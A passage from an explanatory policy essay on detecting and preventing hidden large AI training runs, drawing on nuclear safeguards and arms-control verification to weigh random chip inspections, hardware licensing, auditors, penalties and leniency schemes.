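In theory, random checks can cut the chance of missing a run to as little as 0.01 percent. For the company with 100,000 H100s, a run at the European threshold takes up about 0.8 percent of the year. Inspectors who could recognise the run would need about 290 random checks a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching it. About four times as many checks, roughly 1,150, would raise that chance to 99.99 percent, making a miss a thousand times less likely.

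But those checks cover only machines that inspectors know about. If there is a 1 percent chance that the developer runs the model on a cluster nobody has found, m can't fall below 1 percent. Adding different kinds of checks has a similar limit. Six independent checks that each missed one run in five would together miss fewer than one in 10,000, but a 1 percent chance of a flaw that defeats all six would raise m above 1 percent. The regulator must also be able to stop the runs it finds. If one shutdown order in 100 fails, m is again at least 1 percent.

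When the acceptable figure is this small, preventing the run makes more sense than relying on detecting it. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a regulator would have to authorise each large run before it started. The developer would first submit details of the model, a forecast of its abilities, a timetable, and evidence of agreed safety and security measures. A permit requirement alone would not stop a developer that never applies, so chips or their suppliers would have to enforce it.

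Harack and colleagues describe two ways for hardware to do this. Chips could work at full capacity only while they held a current licence. Or the hardware could lock a finished model with two keys, one held by the developer and one by the inspectors, who would release theirs only after checking the model. With the second method, a slow inspection delays the developer instead of exposing the public to an unchecked model. Both methods depend on hardware that its owner can't defeat, and Harack and colleagues warn that data could still leak out by unexpected routes.

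Governments can also reduce H, the harm from a hidden run. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that governments invest in "resilience", such as by repairing insecure software and spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system for pathogens. If these measures halved H, the acceptable value of m would double.

### How much material, and how soon?

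Nuclear inspectors have had to turn similar judgements into working rules. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of uranium, plutonium or thorium at which inspectors can no longer rule out a state making a bomb. It also estimates the conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn each material into a bomb's metal parts. The table lists these figures alongside the agency's goals for detecting a sudden diversion, which come from an older edition of the IAEA glossary.

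| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds | The same | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

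The closer a nuclear material is to being usable in a bomb, the more often inspectors check it. But the goals for detection time are compromises. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, while inspectors aim to detect missing material within a month. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may accept longer detection times for states if it has concluded that they have declared everything.

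The IAEA's quantities are compromises too. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. Adopting the lower figure would require the underfunded agency to inspect about twice as often, which it would struggle to pay for. Moore therefore describes any change as politically charged, and warns that a state able to build a weapon with less than the official amount could exploit the gap.

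Arms control negotiators judged a treaty by whether they would discover cheating soon enough to respond. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) explains that in the 1970s the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if officials were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration wanted "effective verification", which also covered smaller violations that called for a political response. In practice the two standards were similar. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, told the Senate in 1988 that a treaty on medium-range missiles gave high confidence, "not perfect confidence".

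SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, defended the older standard in its 1985 book *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* The book argues that a system that treats every violation as equally important will be overwhelmed by ambiguities and suspicion. Governments accepted even less verification when the stakes seemed low. The 2002 Moscow Treaty had no verification provisions, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that neither side had any interest in evading it. In terms of the rule, Rumsfeld thought *a* was close to zero.

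### What would the AI equivalents be?

A significant quantity of compute would be the smallest amount for which nobody could rule out a dangerous model. The legal threshold for reporting may be lower, because the regulator wants information about many ordinary models. Baker and colleagues focus on what thousands of high-end chips can do in several months, since checks for smaller amounts would have to be more precise and intrusive.

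The equivalent of conversion time depends on what the developer already has. A company with money but no chips may need a year or more. One with a working cluster needs only as long as the run takes, and one with a nearly finished model might need a few days of fine-tuning. If the significant quantity were 10²⁶ FLOP, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach it at 40 percent of peak speed, so monthly inspections could catch the run at about a tenth of its final size. With 100,000 H100s it would take 29 days, and a monthly inspection might come too late. The largest clusters therefore resemble plutonium metal in their short conversion time and need nearly continuous monitoring.

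Inspectors would also have to add up smaller jobs, because a developer could train a model in short sessions over many months. The IAEA similarly distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes a little at a time.

The significant quantity for AI would keep shrinking as algorithms improve, unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb. IFP estimates that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 H100s 29 days today would take three days next year and about seven hours the year after. If random chip inspections have to increase in proportion, a regulator that needs 770 a year now would need 77,000 a year two years later.

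Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the point at which an enforcement method stops working. They divide enforcement into preventing the misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones, and they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size could reach the European threshold in a month.

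For an agreement between rival states, the time limit is the lead that a violation could erase. IFP estimates that the United States leads China by about eight months. The country that discovers the violation must also have the political will to respond. Woolf notes that many analysts opposed arms treaties during the Cold War because they believed the United States would detect Soviet violations and do nothing.

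### A missed filing

If a company trains a model much like others already on sale and never tells the regulator, the public loses some information and honest competitors are put at a slight disadvantage, for a total loss of perhaps €20 million. Even with a 20 percent chance of such a case each year and no timely detection, the expected annual loss is €4 million. A programme that caught half of these runs in time would save €2 million a year, so it would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that, including the time companies spent dealing with it.

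That budget doesn't justify monitoring devices or permanent inspectors. The regulator could instead rely on a fine larger than what a company gains by not reporting a run, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a yearly comparison of declared runs with chip totals and cloud invoices. None of these requires access to a company's code or data, and they give officials little excuse to search through its research for reasons unrelated to the filing.

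Some companies will miss filings because they honestly disagree with the regulator about what compute to count. SIPRI concludes that verification deters serious secret violations but not the stretching of ambiguous rules. It recommends a standing commission of experts to settle questions about such rules before anyone makes accusations. An AI regulator could similarly give companies a binding answer on what compute to count before the filing deadline.

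A regulator can't tell from a missing filing what kind of run went unreported, so it may assume that the model was ordinary when it was among the most dangerous in the world. It can use chip totals to set priorities, sending a letter about a small gap and inspectors about one large enough for a significant quantity of compute.

### A serious but recoverable risk

Suppose a hidden model could cause €10 billion of damage by hacking before its developer shuts it down. If the chance of an attempt is 5 percent, inspectors have to stop 90 percent of such runs in time. Penalties and tips alone probably wouldn't achieve this, because most tips would arrive too late and a model can attack other systems while it is still in training.

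Resident auditors with access to job logs could check every day for unexplained work. They could compare the logs with power readings and cloud records, and random inspections of chips would make it riskier to falsify the logs. Employees could report undeclared clusters, which the auditors can't see, and a fine based on turnover would give managers a reason not to build them.

If all this lowered m from 90 to 10 percent, it would save €400 million a year. Fifty auditors at €300,000 each would cost €15 million, leaving plenty for equipment and analysis. A government that thought the chance of an attempt was only 0.1 percent would expect to save just €8 million, and might prefer to rotate a smaller team between companies.

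Loss of privacy is a more serious concern here. Harack and colleagues point out that inspectors can erase a computer's memory after a check but can't erase a person's. They describe options ranging from fully automated checks to human inspectors with wide freedom to explore. A sensible compromise would be to automate routine comparisons and bring in people when something looks wrong. People might be most useful for reading short documents such as training plans, since nobody can read an entire set of training data.

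An official with access to every log could leak secrets to a rival company or use the information against a company that had criticised the government. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Getting that approval takes time, so the law might let one official order a short pause and require a wider group to approve a longer one.

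### A forbidden run

An agreement might ban a run because its members fear it would cause €10 trillion of harm, and the rule then allows m to be at most 0.01 percent. For such agreements, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a compute limit as a proxy for danger, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to define a dangerous run directly.

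SIPRI finds that total bans are easier to verify than limits, because any sign of the banned activity is a violation. If an agreement banned all large training runs, inspectors would not have to decide whether a particular run was allowed, but they would still have to distinguish training from running models for customers.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime they expect to be sufficient for chips under control. Each chip would sit in a monitored facility, and inspectors would switch off any hardware they couldn't verify and keep checking that it stayed off. Others would track new chips from the factory, and governments would halt production at any factory they couldn't track.

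Hidden chips would remain the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 percent to specific buildings. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would have to help find them, and penalties would work best on the people who sell, move and install chips.

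No evidence suggests that this or any other regime could keep m down to 0.01 percent. If the members expect €10 trillion of harm, they also have to make attempts rarer and their societies harder to damage, or admit that they are tolerating a larger expected loss, which would be €5 billion a year at an m of 1 percent.

Inspection may be affordable. Baker roughly estimates that inspections for rules on large-scale training would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear safeguards. The greater loss would be the use of chips that nobody could verify. The power to switch off data centres would also be dangerous, since a government could misuse it to cripple a rival's economy or silence a company at home. That power might be justified for a forbidden run, but plainly not for a missed filing.

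### Joining penalties to evidence

Penalties work better when the offence is easy to detect, and missing records are much easier to detect than a hidden training run. An auditor can ask for the log and see whether the company has it. But the fine for a missing log has to be large. Otherwise, a company with an even chance of being fined $1 billion for a hidden run would rather destroy the log and pay, say, $10 million.

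One solution is to fine companies for each hour of chip time they can't explain. A run at the European threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours, so a fine of $60 an hour would come to about $420 million, slightly more than the $400 million gain in the running example. But a company with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so an honest company that lost track of 1 percent of them would owe about $525 million, more than the cheat. Harack and colleagues note that AI chips often break down, so some gaps are inevitable. The law would need to tolerate a small gap and let companies explain a larger one with repair records or power readings.

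This shifts the burden of proof. The regulator only has to show that a gap is large enough for a reportable run, and the company then has to account for it. Baker and colleagues cite a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

Many companies with a gap could be innocent, so a gap should lead first to an inspection. The regulator could fine a company that obstructed the inspection or could not explain the gap afterwards. Prosecutors would still have to prove any crime.

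Signed statements would make individual executives responsible. Once a year, the chief executive could certify that the company's list includes every reportable run by the company and its subsidiaries, much as American executives already certify financial reports. An executive who hides a run would have to lie in writing, and might face a personal penalty that the company couldn't pay on their behalf. To keep executives from deliberately staying ignorant, the law could require the manager of each cluster to certify its chip-hours first. These signatures would add little if everyone who signed was helping to hide the run.

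Leniency gives a company that has already broken the law a reason to come forward. Competition authorities use it against price-fixing cartels, often exempting the first member to confess from penalties. The discount has to be fairly precise, though. If the company in the example faces a 50 percent chance of a $1 billion penalty, silence costs it $500 million on average, so it will confess only if the reduced penalty is lower than that. But if the reduced penalty is below the $400 million gain, a company could profit by hiding a run and then confessing. At a 40 percent chance of detection, no reduced penalty meets both conditions.

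A short grace period avoids most of this problem. A company that corrects its filing within 30 days has usually gained little from the delay, so the regulator can waive nearly the whole fine. For older runs, the regulator could confiscate the gain before discounting the fine, and grant immunity to the first employee who provides evidence.

Anomalies can help a regulator decide where to send its auditors. Under Harack and colleagues' licensing scheme, a late request to renew a chip's licence could immediately trigger an inspection. Unusual power use, a gap in the logs or a tip could do the same. SIPRI says that uncertainty about what monitors can see adds to deterrence, which is a reason to keep the exact triggers secret. It also warns that too much secrecy leaves the public unable to judge whether the system works, so the regulator should publish how many audits it conducts and what they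 find.

If regulators audit only anomalies, they will miss any run that doesn't cause one. A regulator might oversee 100 clusters, using a monthly screen that flags 10 and catches 80 percent of hidden runs. If a thorough audit costs €1 million and always finds any hidden run, auditing the 10 flagged clusters and 5 others at random costs €15 million and catches about 81 percent of hidden runs. To catch 90 percent, the regulator has to audit half of the unflagged clusters, which brings the total to €55 million. In the €10 billion case, the extra €40 million would prevent about €44 million of expected losses, so it would barely be worth spending.

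### Developing the tools before anyone needs them

IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology, through the threat of legal action alone. This is plausible for missed filings, but less convincing for a dangerous training run that a large company could finish in a few days, because the threat depends on the chance of discovery, which nobody has measured.

The think tank is more worried about international agreements. Like others who want new tools before a deal with China, it expects an agreement made today to mean large-scale inspections or shutdowns. It warns that a plan to "pace" AI research could then become a plan to pause it. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide are developing better tools.

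IFP proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation set up a consortium with industry to speed up this work. The consortium would award grants and prizes, and provide hardware for experiments, since a single modern rack of AI servers can cost more than $3 million. It would then coordinate construction of a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund prototypes, as it did in the 1960s with Project Vela, which developed ways to verify a ban on nuclear tests.

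This preparation could be worthwhile even if an agreement is unlikely. If the work cost $200 million and governments had only a 5 percent chance of ever needing it, it would break even on average if it saved $4 billion when needed, which is about ten weeks' sales for a company the size of the developer in the running example. However, the industry would help design the checks on itself and might favour ones that are cheap to pass. Governments might also be tempted to use the tools for other purposes.

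One of IFP's proposals would help with the first concern and the lack of evidence about m. Each team would receive a small computing cluster and agree to a mock treaty. Teams would then compete for prizes by breaking the treaty without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken it.

The results could provide the first realistic estimates of how often the checks fail, but showing that failures are very rare would take many more tests. If inspectors caught every one of 29 independent attempts, they could be 95 percent confident that m was below 10 percent, at least against opponents of similar skill. To be equally confident that m was below 0.01 percent, they would have to catch about 30,000 attempts in a row.
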